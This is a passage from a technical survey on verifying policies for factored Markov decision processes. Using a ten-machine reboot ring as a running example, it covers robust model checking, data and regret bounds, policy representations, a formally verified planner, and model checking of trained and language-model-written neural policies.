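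Searching a larger, convex set that contains the true one takes less computation. The guarantee remains valid because the larger set's worst case is at least as bad. Interval arithmetic, which the PRISM model checker already used, bounds each joint probability separately. In the example, the chance that both machines fail lies between 0.02 and 0.18, and the other three outcomes have their own bounds. These bounds allow the distribution 0.18, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.44, in which the second machine fails with probability 0.42, above its upper limit of 0.3. The worst chance of exactly one failure rises from 0.58 to 0.70.

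McCormick envelopes, a tool from nonlinear optimisation, keep the joint probabilities tied to p and q. Since p is at least 0.2 and q is at least 0.1, the product (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) can't be negative. Multiplying this out and writing h for pq gives the first of four inequalities, and the other limits give the rest:

h ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02
h ≥ 0.3p + 0.6q − 0.18
h ≤ 0.1p + 0.6q − 0.06
h ≤ 0.3p + 0.2q − 0.06

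At p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the envelopes allow any h from 0.06 to 0.10, where the true value is 0.08. At the extreme values of p and q, they allow only the true product. An h of 0.18 is therefore possible only when p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, which rules out the impossible distribution above. For two variables with two values each, the envelopes describe exactly the set of all averages of products, so the worst chance of one failure is again 0.58. With more variables, the method multiplies them in one at a time and applies the four inequalities each time.

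### What the larger sets cost

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the three methods on seven problems, allowing each probability to be off by up to 0.025. Five of those problems are shown here. Higher values are better for the first four, and lower values are better for the chain.

| Problem | Exact value | Time (s) | Interval arithmetic | Time (s) | McCormick | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
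| Aircraft | 0.73 | 2,535.8 | 0.65 | 6.1 | 0.73 | 43.7 |
| Drones | 0.69 | 2,125.8 | 0.63 | 90.2 | 0.69 | 190.7 |
| Stock trading | 25.43 | 67.6 | 17.60 | 16.0 | 25.43 | 67.5 |
| Ten machines | 50.70 | 66.7 | 46.66 | 34.1 | 50.70 | 64.1 |
| Chain | 331.34 | 778.1 | 451.28 | 0.6 | 331.34 | 7.6 |

In the aircraft problem, the value is the probability that a plane crosses a grid without coming too close to another plane that manoeuvres arbitrarily. Interval arithmetic is by far the fastest method on this problem, but it can guarantee a probability of only 0.65, when 0.73 is achievable. McCormick envelopes matched the exact value on all seven problems, to the two decimal places reported.

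They were hardly faster than checking every combination on the machine network, because each machine has only two conditions and so there are few combinations to avoid. They saved much more on problems like the aircraft and the drones, which have two variables with many values each.

The amount of uncertainty affected the aircraft result more than the choice of method did. When each probability could be off by up to 0.01, the exact guarantee was 0.85. At 0.1, the exact guarantee was 0.04 and interval arithmetic gave 0.004, so better optimisation can't make up for data that poor.

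### How much data the structure saved

As the first section described, a factored learner on the aircraft problem needed far less data to match the guarantee a flat learner got from a million trajectories. Schnitzer and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other problems with three factored methods. One used L1 sets and added their radii, and the other two used Clopper-Pearson intervals.

| Problem | Guarantee reached | Flat | L1, radii added | Interval arithmetic | McCormick |
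|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.50 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen lake | 72.84 steps | 1,000,000 | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| Stock trading | 3.90 | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| Machine network | 35.34 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Drones | 0.07 | 1,000,000 | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

On the machine network, knowing the structure reduced the data needed by only a quarter when the learner added up L1 radii, but by a factor of 77 when it used tighter intervals and McCormick envelopes. Much of the benefit of known structure therefore depends on how carefully the learner combines the uncertainties of the parts. According to the paper, the interval-based methods consistently beat the L1 method, but on the drone problem interval arithmetic needed more than twice as many trajectories as L1.

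Some of the ratios are less impressive than they look because the flat learner did so badly. On the drone problem, it took a million trajectories to guarantee a 7% chance of a safe delivery, which nobody would accept, and the factored learner's 1,300 trajectories guaranteed no more than that.

Learners that needed less data didn't always take less computing time. On the aircraft problem, the McCormick learner took 290 seconds to reach the target, while interval arithmetic took 130 seconds, although it needed more trajectories. On the machine network, however, the McCormick learner took 52 minutes and the flat learner took over 14 hours.

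### The theory of learning with a known graph

Experiments on a few problems can't show whether the savings are general, but theoretical work has addressed the question. Kearns and Daphne Koller gave the first result in 1999. Their agent marks a table entry as known once it has enough observations, and plans either to collect reward using known entries or to reach unknown ones. If every entry is accurate to within a small error α, the predicted average reward of any policy over T steps is within ε of the truth. The number of steps needed to reach this accuracy grows polynomially with the number of table entries instead of the number of states.

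The polynomial is enormous, though. For ℓ table entries and rewards of at most 1, α has to be around (ε/(T²ℓ))², and each entry needs about 1/α² observations. The ring has 160 entries, counting both outcomes of each row, so with 200 steps and ε = 0.1, each needs about 10³¹ observations, ignoring constants. Alexander Strehl's paper *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored-State MDPs* extends the result to a more general setting and adds an algorithm that uses confidence intervals. Schnitzer and colleagues' L1 method builds on that analysis.

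Later work mostly measures regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. For flat models with S states and A actions, it was already known that any algorithm will have regret of at least order √(SAT) after T steps on some MDPs. An agent therefore needs a number of steps proportional to SA before it can be sure of performing well. Osband and Van Roy (2014) prove in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* that if the agent knows the graph, its regret bound can depend on the sizes of the individual tables instead of S and A.

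One algorithm builds a confidence set for each probability table and plans for the most favourable model those sets allow. The other samples a model from the current posterior distribution and plans for that. Planning for the best case makes the agent try actions it has little data on, which helps exploration but is the opposite of what a safety guarantee needs.

Two papers tightened the bound for agents that learn in episodes of H steps. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) removed the dependence on the number of values per variable and reduced the dependence on H. It also showed that no single lower bound covers every graph, so the limits have to be worked out for particular kinds of structure. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020)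 tightened the bound further by splitting the variance of the total reward into one part per variable.

In the table below, m is the number of variables, K is the number of values each can take and J is the number of parent settings per variable, including the relevant actions. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the data needed to learn the rewards.

| Result | Regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible for a flat learner | √(HSAT) |
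| Osband and Van Roy | mH√(KJT) |
| Tian and colleagues | m√(HJT) |
| Chen and colleagues | √(mHJT) |
| Lower limit for factored learners, when all tables are the same size | √(HJT) |

For the ring, SA is 11,264. Treating the action as ten separate reboot switches makes J equal to 8 and mJ equal to 80. Regret per step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so at these rates a flat learner needs about 141 times as many steps as the algorithm of Chen and colleagues. Their bound also improved on Osband and Van Roy's through better analysis. With 200-step episodes, Osband and Van Roy's bound implies 4,000 times as many steps for the same average regret. Chen and colleagues' bound is still √m times the lower limit, or about 3.2 times for the ring.

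Chen and colleagues also apply their method to hard budgets, where an episode ends as soon as the agent overspends. A flat learner would have to include the remaining budget in the state, so two budgets of 100 units each would multiply the number of states by about 10,000. But the next budget is the old one minus the cost, so the agent only needs to learn the distribution of costs in each original state. This structure holds by arithmetic, so it doesn't need testing. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

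Xu and Tewari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, study agents that are never reset, which is closer to how a real network runs. Their bound has the form Dm√(KJT), where the diameter D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. The diameter can be misleading in a factored model. In their example, two independent counters each move one place forwards or backwards around a circle of four positions at every step. The sum of their positions stays either odd or even, so half the joint states are unreachable and the diameter is infinite, yet an agent can easily learn each counter separately. They propose a measure that adds up how much each variable alone can affect future reward, and use it to prove a tighter bound, but for an algorithm that nobody yet knows how to run efficiently.

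They also tested their two practical algorithms on networks of four and seven machines, where both had lower regret than an earlier factored method. For these tests, they tuned the width of the confidence sets, replacing a constant of 18 in the theory with 0.03. That tuning is reasonable when the goal is reward, but a verifier couldn't use the resulting sets because they are too narrow to have the proven coverage.

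Low regret is a weaker result than a robust value because it limits the total loss over a long run but gives little information about how often the agent's current policy will cause a rare failure.

### Recent results

Work on flat learners has now settled how much data they need. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that estimating a model and planning in it is as efficient as any method can be, up to logarithmic factors. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) removes the gap in the logarithms as well. To find a policy within ε of the best, when the learner can sample any state and action, the number of samples is proportional to

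SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

This grows in proportion to S, whereas the ring's 1.63 billion grows roughly with S², because the L1 requirement means the engineer must accurately estimate all 1,024 probabilities in every distribution. A flat learner needs much less data if it only has to find a good policy. The ratio of 252 between the two ring totals is therefore specific to the L1 requirement, and the 141 from the regret bounds is probably a fairer estimate of how much data the structure saves.

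For factored models, earlier results imply a sample count that grows with the sum of the table sizes. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, schedule the samples so that each one updates several tables at once. In favourable cases, the count then grows only with the size of the largest table. Their method also works when the factorization is only approximate. For the ring, the largest table has size 8 and the sum is 80, but the one-reboot limit hinders this reduction because no schedule can observe two reboots in the same step.

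### Planning still visits every state

These savings are in data, and most of the theory leaves aside the computation that planning takes. Kearns counts each call to the planner as one step of computation. Osband and Van Roy assume that a planner is available. Xu and Tewari say that no planner for factored models is both efficient and accurate. Tian and colleagues use ordinary value iteration, which takes as much computation as it would in a flat model.

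One exception is *Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs*, which uses a planner that runs in polynomial time. The planner's error depends on how well a chosen set of simple functions represents the true values, and a poor choice can make the error large.

The robust planner of Schnitzer and colleagues also updates a value for every complete state. It solves a linear program for each state and action. When the program uses McCormick envelopes, its number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten machines, there are 11,264 state-action pairs, and each program has 36,905 constraints.

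Doubling the ring to twenty machines raises the factored sample count from 6.5 million to about 56 million, using the same L1 method. A simulator or a large fleet could supply that much data, but the planner would then have to solve a linear program with nearly 80 million constraints for each of 22 million state-action pairs on every sweep.

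## Choosing the form of the policy

Eighty numbers describe the ring, but a good policy for it may need a much longer description. The form the planner's designer chooses for the policy limits how well the agent can perform and affects how much work it takes to check the agent.

### Why the solution doesn't factor

Suppose nobody reboots any machines. Machine 1's chance of working at the next step depends on machines 1 and 10. Its chance of working two steps from now also depends on machine 9, as in the earlier model that merged two steps into one. Each further step adds one more machine, so from the ninth step on, the chance depends on all ten. The value function adds up rewards over all future steps, so it also depends on all ten.

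*Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 1999) pointed out that value functions lose the model's structure in this way, but argued that many are close to a sum of functions that each depend on a few variables. The value function generally comes to depend on every variable that influences a reward, even indirectly (Koller and Parr, 2000, *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*). That usually means most of the model's variables, because most can affect the reward under some sequence of actions (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020, *CAMPs*).

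The distribution over states doesn't stay factored either. If all ten machines start out working, each works after one step with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. After two steps, machines 1 and 2 are correlated, again as in the merged model. Each is down with probability 0.118, so both would be down with probability 0.014 if they were independent, but the true probability is 0.033. Tracking the machines separately and multiplying their probabilities therefore underestimates the risk of joint failures, which the safety property is about.

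The best action depends on every machine for a different reason, which is that the administrator can reboot only one per step. Rebooting a machine raises its chance of working at the next step by these amounts:

| Machine now | Predecessor now | Gain from rebooting |
|---|---|---|
| failed | failed | 0.976 |
| failed | working | 0.953 |
| working | failed | 0.525 |
| working | working | 0.050 |

Each gain depends on only two machines. But an administrator who wants the most machines working at the next step has to find the largest gain in the whole ring, so whether to reboot machine 1 depends on the other nine.

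Suppose machines 1 and 2 have failed and the rest work. The table favours rebooting machine 2, whose predecessor is also down. Over two steps, however, rebooting machine 1 first gives a higher expected number of working machines. Machine 3 has a 52.5% chance of failing during the first step either way. If it fails after the administrator has chosen to reboot machine 1, machines 2 and 3 are down, and machine 4 is the only working machine with a failed predecessor. If the administrator has chosen machine 2 instead, machines 1 and 3 are down, and machines 2 and 4 both have failed predecessors.

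Running a fixed policy like this in the factored MDP also produces an unfactored Markov chain, which is the system a verifier has to check. Machine 1's next condition now depends on whether the policy reboots it, and therefore on all ten machines, so its table grows from 8 rows to 1,024.

### When no short policy exists

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) shows that some compact models very likely have no compact optimal policy, not even one that is hard to find. In its construction, the agent's early actions write down a random logical formula over n true-or-false variables. The agent then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, after which the model draws a random assignment of the variables. Declaring "unsatisfiable" gives a reward of 2. Declaring "satisfiable" gives a reward of 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment satisfies the formula and 1 if it doesn't.

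For n = 10, if exactly one of the 1,024 assignments satisfies the formula, the average reward for declaring "satisfiable" is (1,023 + 2,048)/1,024, or just under 3. If none does, the reward is 1. An optimal policy therefore chooses "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so it solves a standard NP-complete problem for every formula of that size.

If such policies always had polynomial-size descriptions from which the agent could compute its next action in polynomial time, then polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP (NP ⊆ P/poly). The polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, would then collapse to its second level, though most complexity theorists believe it doesn't.

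Liberatore's models can use any small circuit to compute transitions, but limiting each variable to a few parents doesn't avoid the problem, according to *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues. In the paper's models, every variable has a bounded number of parents and the reward depends on a single variable. The state records the memory of a small computer running a question-and-answer protocol, and the agent's actions supply the answers. No polynomial-size circuit can compute a policy that always gets within a polynomial factor of the best reward, unless P/poly contains all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That would be even more surprising than P/poly containing NP. Circuits can compute essentially any standard parametric form, so the result covers polynomial-size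 neural networks too.

These are worst cases built for proofs, and they don't rule out good short policies for ordinary problems. A short policy can exist even where the value function is complicated. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) gives an example in which the state is n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all are zero. The agent can reach the reward only if the number of ones is even, which can't be determined from any n − 1 of the bits. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the transitions but not the value function. Yet the policy only has to flip two ones at each step. Someone who wants a short object to verify may therefore do better to look for a short policy than a short value function.

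### Decision trees and diagrams

Decision trees like the one for painting a part can also store a policy or a value function, with an action or a value at each leaf. A decision diagram merges identical branches of such a tree, which can make it much smaller. To decide whether at least four of the ten machines are down, a tree needs 329 test nodes, whatever the order of the tests. A diagram needs 28, because it can merge all branches with the same number of failures so far.

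*Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (1995) introduced an algorithm that builds optimal policies without listing every state. Hoey, St. Aubin and colleagues later used decision diagrams for both value functions and policies, on problems with up to 63 million states. These methods depend on many states sharing a value. If the ten machines earned 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the reward for a single step could take 1,024 different values, and even a diagram would need a separate leaf for each. In *Approximating Value Trees in Structured Dynamic Programming* (1996), Boutilier and Dearden keep the tree small by pruning it until each leaf holds a range of values, and prove bounds on the resulting error.

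Another approach is to fix the size of the policy tree and search for the best tree of that size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) uses a linear program over how often the agent takes each action in each state, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used for side effects, and adds yes-or-no variables for the tree's tests and leaves. Trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves, got close to optimal reward on 8 of 13 problems. On one navigation problem, a tree with seven tests did as well as a 68-test tree that reproduced the optimal policy exactly.

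The results were worse on three problems about rebooting seven or eight machines. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, the trees scored 0.92, 0.58 and 0.70. Some of this loss came from the search, which ran out of time on all three. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) used a faster method that alternates between evaluating a tree and finding a better one. At the same depth, their trees scored 0.94 and 0.81 on the two eight-machine problems, but on two models of a communication protocol their best trees scored below 0.003, hardly better than random. They prove that their method converges to an optimal policy when a tree of the chosen size can represent one.

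A depth-3 tree has at most eight leaves, each with one action, so its policy can reboot at most eight of the ten machines in the ring. A machine that the policy never reboots works only about 49% of the time in the long run, even if its predecessor never fails. With at least two such machines, it is much harder to keep the number of failures at three or below.

A reader can at least spot this flaw by looking at the leaves. Small trees are also convenient to check, because each path from root to leaf is a condition that a modeller can copy into PRISM.

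Training a strong policy and copying it into a small tree can produce a worse tree than optimising the tree directly. On a 12-by-12 grid with holes, Vos and Verwer's trees scored 0.68, while trees from VIPER, an imitation method, scored 0.19. The imitated policy was too complex for the tree to copy, and VIPER used some of its leaves on a part of the grid that its own policy never reached.

### Sums of small functions

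Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value function by a weighted sum of basis functions, each of which depends on a few variables. For the ring, the simplest choice is a constant plus one function per machine, equal to 1 if the machine works and 0 if it doesn't:

V(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

One of their two algorithms finds the eleven weights with a linear program:

minimise Σ α(x) V(x) over all states x
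subject to V(x) ≥ R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x' | x, a) V(x') for every state x and action a

The weight α(x) determines how much state x matters to the fit. The program has eleven unknowns but 11,264 constraints, one for each state-action pair.

To shrink the program, Guestrin and colleagues eliminate one variable at a time. For a given action, all 1,024 constraints hold if the largest value of the right side minus the left side, over all states, is at most zero. This difference is a sum of terms that each involve at most two neighbouring machines. Machine 1 shares terms only with machines 10 and 2, so the program can replace every term involving machine 1 with a new function of machines 10 and 2, which has four unknown values. Each value must be at least as large as the sum of the old terms for either condition of machine 1, which takes eight inequalities. Repeating this around the ring gives about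 70 inequalities per action instead of 1,024. For forty machines, it gives about 310 instead of more than a trillion.

The smaller program has exactly the same solutions for the weights. Guestrin and colleagues report results on problems with over 10⁴⁰ states. The method works less well when variables have many neighbours, because eliminating a variable creates a function of all its neighbours.

The agent chooses the action that looks best one step ahead according to V. Koller and Parr show that such a policy can be written as a priority list of rules. Each rule has a condition on a few variables, an action, and the action's bonus over doing nothing. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. For the ring, this gives 40 rules, four for each machine, which an engineer can read and a verifier can translate directly.

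If every machine has the same weight, as the ring's symmetry suggests, the rules are in the same order as the table of gains. The policy then makes the mistake described earlier and reboots machine 2 before machine 1, because this V depends only on how many machines are working, not on which ones are neighbours. Basis functions over neighbouring pairs can represent the difference, but each rule then depends on four machines, and the list grows to 160 rules.

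Guestrin and colleagues' other algorithm, approximate policy iteration, alternates between fitting V to the current policy and choosing a new policy from V. If it converges, the final policy's loss compared with the best possible one, from any starting state, is at most

2γβ / (1 − γ)

where β is the largest one-step error in the fitted V, which the algorithm computes as it runs. This bound can be loose. With γ = 0.9, a ring that never failed would earn 100 in total. A sum of one effect for a machine's own condition and another for its predecessor's misses each of the four working probabilities by at least 0.113 in the worst entry. Over ten machines, such errors can add up to 1.13, and a β of that size would allow a loss of about 20.

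The bound also concerns total reward, so it doesn't directly limit the probability that four machines are down at once. That event depends on all ten machines and isn't a sum of small functions. Fitting this kind of value function to the safety property would be harder than fitting one to the number of working machines.

### Policies with local inputs

A designer can keep the running system factored by letting each decision depend only on nearby variables. On the ring, purely local rules would conflict whenever two machines needed a reboot in the same step. The administrator can avoid this by taking the machines in fixed turns, checking machine 1 at step 1, machine 2 at step 2 and so on, and rebooting each one if it is down. Each machine's next condition then depends only on its own condition, its predecessor's condition and the step number.

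This reduces performance a lot. A machine that fails just after its turn will probably stay down for the next nine steps, and the chance that its successor keeps working through even three of them is 11%. An administrator who could see the whole ring would reboot the failed machine at once. Local safety filters, discussed later under splitting the check into parts, can lose performance for similar reasons.

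Ignoring distant machines does less harm if their influence fades with distance. Suppose all ten machines start out working and nobody reboots anything. If machine 10 starts out failed instead, machine 1's chance of working after one step drops by 0.475. The drop is 0.215 after two steps if only machine 9 starts out failed, and 0.093 after three steps if only machine 8 does. But these effects grow with time because failed machines tend to stay down. Machine 9's effect rises from 0.215 after two steps to 0.373 after three.

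When the administrator follows fixed turns, discounting limits the effect of distant machines. A machine k places upstream can't affect machine 1 before step k, so it changes machine 1's total discounted reward by at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and nine places, this limit is 3.9 out of a possible 10, which is too weak to be useful. The limit falls below 0.1 only at 44 places or more. It doesn't apply to a policy that depends on the state of the whole ring, because a distant failure can then take away machine 1's reboot in the next step.

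Weak coupling gives a stronger limit. Without reboots, a machine's own condition can change its chance of working at the next step by up to 0.9025, and its predecessor's condition can change it by up to 0.475, for a total of about 1.38. If this total times γ is below 1, a standard coupling argument shows that a machine's influence on discounted reward shrinks by a constant factor with each place along the ring. For this ring, that requires γ below about 0.73. For a safety property over a long period with no discounting, the total itself would have to be below 1. Frequent reboots could lower the total by making failures less persistent, so whether local inputs are enough depends partly on the policy.

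An agent can also make variables irrelevant by restricting its own behaviour. In one of Chitnis and colleagues' problems, a robot has to reach an object while moving obstacles out of its way. If it rules out entering certain rooms, it can drop the obstacles in those rooms from its model. In another of their examples, a household robot that stays indoors can ignore the weather. Chitnis and colleagues train a neural network to choose the restriction for each task, trading reward against planning time, and note that the result is usually not optimal. Such a restriction is useful for verification because it is an explicit condition that a checker can test.

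### An unrestricted neural policy

A large enough network that takes all ten conditions as inputs can represent any policy for the ring, including the best one. But training may not find that policy and does not give a bound on the loss like Guestrin and colleagues' bound.

Known structure can make training more efficient. *FactoredRL Leveraging Factored Graphs for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes networks that follow the model's graph. Adding them to three standard learning algorithms reduced the experience needed on a range of problems. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization* (2022) reports that data generated by a learned model helps agents in factored environments with very many combinations of variables. It also shows theoretically that learning a model first can narrow down the possible value functions more than learning values directly from the same data.

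None of this makes the finished network readable. On the ring, a verifier can still run it on all 1,024 states and record its choices in an ordinary table. Gross did much the same for the blood bank, using only the states the policy could reach. With forty machines, there are about a trillion states, and the verifier has no short list of rules to group them. Even short rules wouldn't remove all the difficulty, because computing the expected reward of a compactly written policy is hard in general.

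### Verifying the planner instead of its policy

With all these options, someone must check a new policy each time the planner runs. Another approach is to prove once that the planning program is correct. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025) did this for Guestrin and colleagues' policy iteration algorithm in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people write the main steps of a proof and a small trusted program checks every inference.

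They prove that the program's priority list chooses the best action one step ahead, that the error it computes is the true maximum over all states, and that its compact linear program is equivalent to the one with a constraint for every state. From these results they derive the error bound: if the weights converge, the fitted value function differs from the optimal one by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the computed error. They then prove that an executable version matches the abstract algorithm and export it as a Scala program. The development takes about 20,000 lines, two-thirds of them for producing executable code.

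Schäffeler and Abdulaziz solve the linear programs with an existing solver, which their proof doesn't cover, and check each answer with a verified certificate checker. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose feasible solutions bound the objective value of the original. The solver returns a solution to each. If both satisfy their constraints and reach the same objective value, both are optimal, and the checker accepts the answer. A faulty solver may leave the planner without a result, but the checker will reject any wrong solution.

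The guarantee requires exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, and this limits the size of the problems. With γ = 0.9, the verified planner gave these results on rings of machines:

| Machines | States | Constraints in the linear program | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 4,378 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 25,258 | 12.4 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 79,978 | 92.2 |

On larger rings, the solver couldn't find an exact solution. On a simpler, star-shaped network of machines, the planner handled 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion, in 45 seconds. Both results are far below the 10⁴⁰ states that Guestrin and colleagues handled with unverified software.

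While writing the proof, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also found what they believe is an oversight in the original algorithm. When choosing which variables a rule should test, the algorithm includes those that matter under the rule's own action but omits those that matter only under doing nothing. A rebooted machine works regardless of its past condition, so the definition, read literally, could give the ring's reboot rules nothing to test. But the bonus for rebooting machine 1 depends on machines 1 and 10, because they determine what happens without the reboot. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also had to give separate names to variables in different parts of the linear program to keep them from interfering, which the original paper doesn't discuss.

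The finished proof applies to any factored model of this type, so an engineer who re-estimates the ring's probabilities can run the planner again without proving anything new. The proof shows that the reported bound is correct, but with badly chosen basis functions the planner can still return a poor policy and a bound too large to be useful. The bound also covers only discounted reward, so an engineer who needs the probability of a fourth failure to stay below 1% still has to check the policy itself.

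## Checking the trained policy against the model

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so the most direct check is to build that chain and run a model checker on it. The network can remain a black box, because this requires only the network's action in each state.

### Listing the states the policy reaches

COOL-MC, the tool used in Gross's platelet study, builds the chain only from states the policy can reach. It stops exploring at any state that already determines whether the property holds, such as one with an empty store.

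The full blood bank model has 1,684,220 states. Checking the risk of running out under the trained network involves only 5,209 of them, with 41,987 transitions. COOL-MC evaluates the network once per state, so the network's three hidden layers of 256 neurons add little computation. Gross doesn't report running times.

Each day takes two steps in the model, one for the order and one for the demand, so the 2.9% chance of running out within 200 steps covers 100 days. Storm can also check other properties of the same chain. In about half of the stockouts, the stock had never fallen below five units beforehand, so a manager watching for low stock would have had no warning. Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. This changed the action in 11.8% of the reachable states but lowered the risk only from 2.9% to 2.87%.

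These answers are exact only for the property as written. The model labels a state "empty" when no stock is left, and it adds the pending order in the same step as it subtracts the day's demand. If demand exceeds the stock on a Wednesday and any order arrives on Thursday morning, the blood bank has turned someone away, but no state is labeled "empty", so the 2.9% leaves out the shortage.

### Whether any policy could pass

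A model checker can also leave the choice of actions open and compute the lowest risk any policy could reach. For the blood bank, Gross reports a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly a hundred million times lower than the network's risk. Gross had trained the network to balance shortages against waste, so it was unlikely to match a policy computed for this property. Still, if the full model is small enough to solve and the property is what matters most, an engineer could use the computed policy instead of training a network.

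For the ring, we can show before training that no policy satisfies the property, which allows at most a 1% chance that four or more machines are down at once at some point in 200 steps. Whatever the state, the administrator leaves at least nine machines alone, and each of these has at least a 5% chance of being down at the next step. The chance that four or more are down at the next step is therefore at least 0.064%. This accumulates to more than 1% over 16 steps and at least 12% over 200. This argument rules out the property unless the 5% failure rate drops to about 2.6%, and the real requirement is stricter because failures spread. The engineer can still compare policies by their risk, but has to relax the limit or improve the machines to make the property achievable.

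Computing one policy's risk by enumeration takes more computation for the ring than for the blood bank. A day's demand at the blood bank can lead to at most 21 next states, whereas in a ring of ten machines, each of the nine left alone may work or fail, which gives 512 next states. Under a fixed policy, that ring has about half a million transitions, and a ring of twenty has about 550 billion.

The property greatly reduces the number of states to check. Only 176 of the 1,024 states have three or fewer failures, and the checker can merge the rest into a single bad state because the property has already failed in them. With forty machines and the same limit of three, 10,701 of about a trillion states remain, provided that the tool computes the transitions between them directly instead of listing every successor. If the limit grows with the ring, to 12 failures out of forty, 9.1 billion states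 remain.

### Networks written by a language model

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) applied the same check to networks built without training. A language model received the PRISM file, the property and the shape of the network, and wrote out every weight. COOL-MC and Storm then checked the network. If the network failed, the language model received the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and edited the weights.

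Named variables make this possible. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0, to its weighted sum. For a whole-number variable f and a threshold c, the difference ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c) is 1 when f is at least c and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can combine several such tests into a rule. On the ring, ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₁₀) is 1 exactly when machines 1 and 10 are both down. Forty neurons of this kind can reproduce the table of reboot gains from the previous section, and therefore the policy of always choosing the reboot with the largest gain. So a network can be readable, although training rarely produces weights that people can read this way.

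Gross used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to produce neural networks for a slippery grid, a taxi with limited fuel and a simple stock market. These problems had between 17 and 14,551 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In all 18 runs, the language model's first network reached the best possible probability of success.

In the taxi results, agreement with optimal actions predicted safety poorly. Two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but completed both jobs with probability 1, because their errors were in states that didn't affect the outcome. In another run, the taxi also had to avoid carrying a passenger when it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. One round of editing raised a network's agreement with the optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but its probability of meeting this requirement fell from 1 to 0. A further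 edit, based on the model checker's result, restored that probability.

Six of the taxi networks were then tested on a third job that their specification didn't include. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. A proof for two jobs doesn't cover states that occur only after the second job is done.

### Decision diagrams and what a network does to them

PRISM and Storm can also work on many states at once by storing sets of states and tables of probabilities as decision diagrams. As in the previous section, a diagram for "at least four of ten machines are down" needs 28 tests, and with forty machines it needs 148. The checker combines whole diagrams in each step of its calculation, so its work depends on the sizes of the diagrams rather than the number of states.

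Factored models suit this method because each variable's table depends only on its parents. The checker multiplies the tables to get joint probabilities, and the resulting diagram stays small if many of the products are equal. Suppose all ten machines are working and nobody reboots any. If the machines share one table, the probability of a next state depends only on how many machines fail, so the 1,024 next states have just 11 different probabilities. If an engineer estimated each machine's table separately, all 1,024 probabilities are probably different, and a diagram with one leaf per distinct value saves very little space.

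The policy adds another diagram, because the checker needs a record of the states in which the administrator reboots each machine. This diagram needs almost no tests if the policy reboots the machines in a fixed rotation, but it can need an enormous number if the policy is a neural network. A single neuron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A diagram that reads the machines in order has to keep apart all partial totals that could still lead to different results. After k machines, there are at most k + 1 totals if the weights are equal, but there can be 2ᵏ with the unrelated weights that training produces, and a layer of 32 neurons has 32 totals to track together. In the worst case, a diagram for a yes-or-no function of forty variables needs about 39 billion tests. A trained network may be much simpler than that, but this is hard to tell from its weights.

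Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, tried the diagram-based engines of PRISM and Storm on neural policies for planning puzzles. Every run exceeded 12 hours or 4 GB of memory. The results don't isolate the policy's effect, because the researchers also had to enlarge the model to encode the network's internal calculations.

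Diagrams can also grow too large when no network is involved. Schmalz and Jain (*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, 2026) started from a compact diagram of the failure states and worked backwards to find all states from which failure is unavoidable. After a few steps, the diagrams used up the available memory. Value functions lose their structure in a similar way, because each step back can add variables.

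### How hard the check is in general

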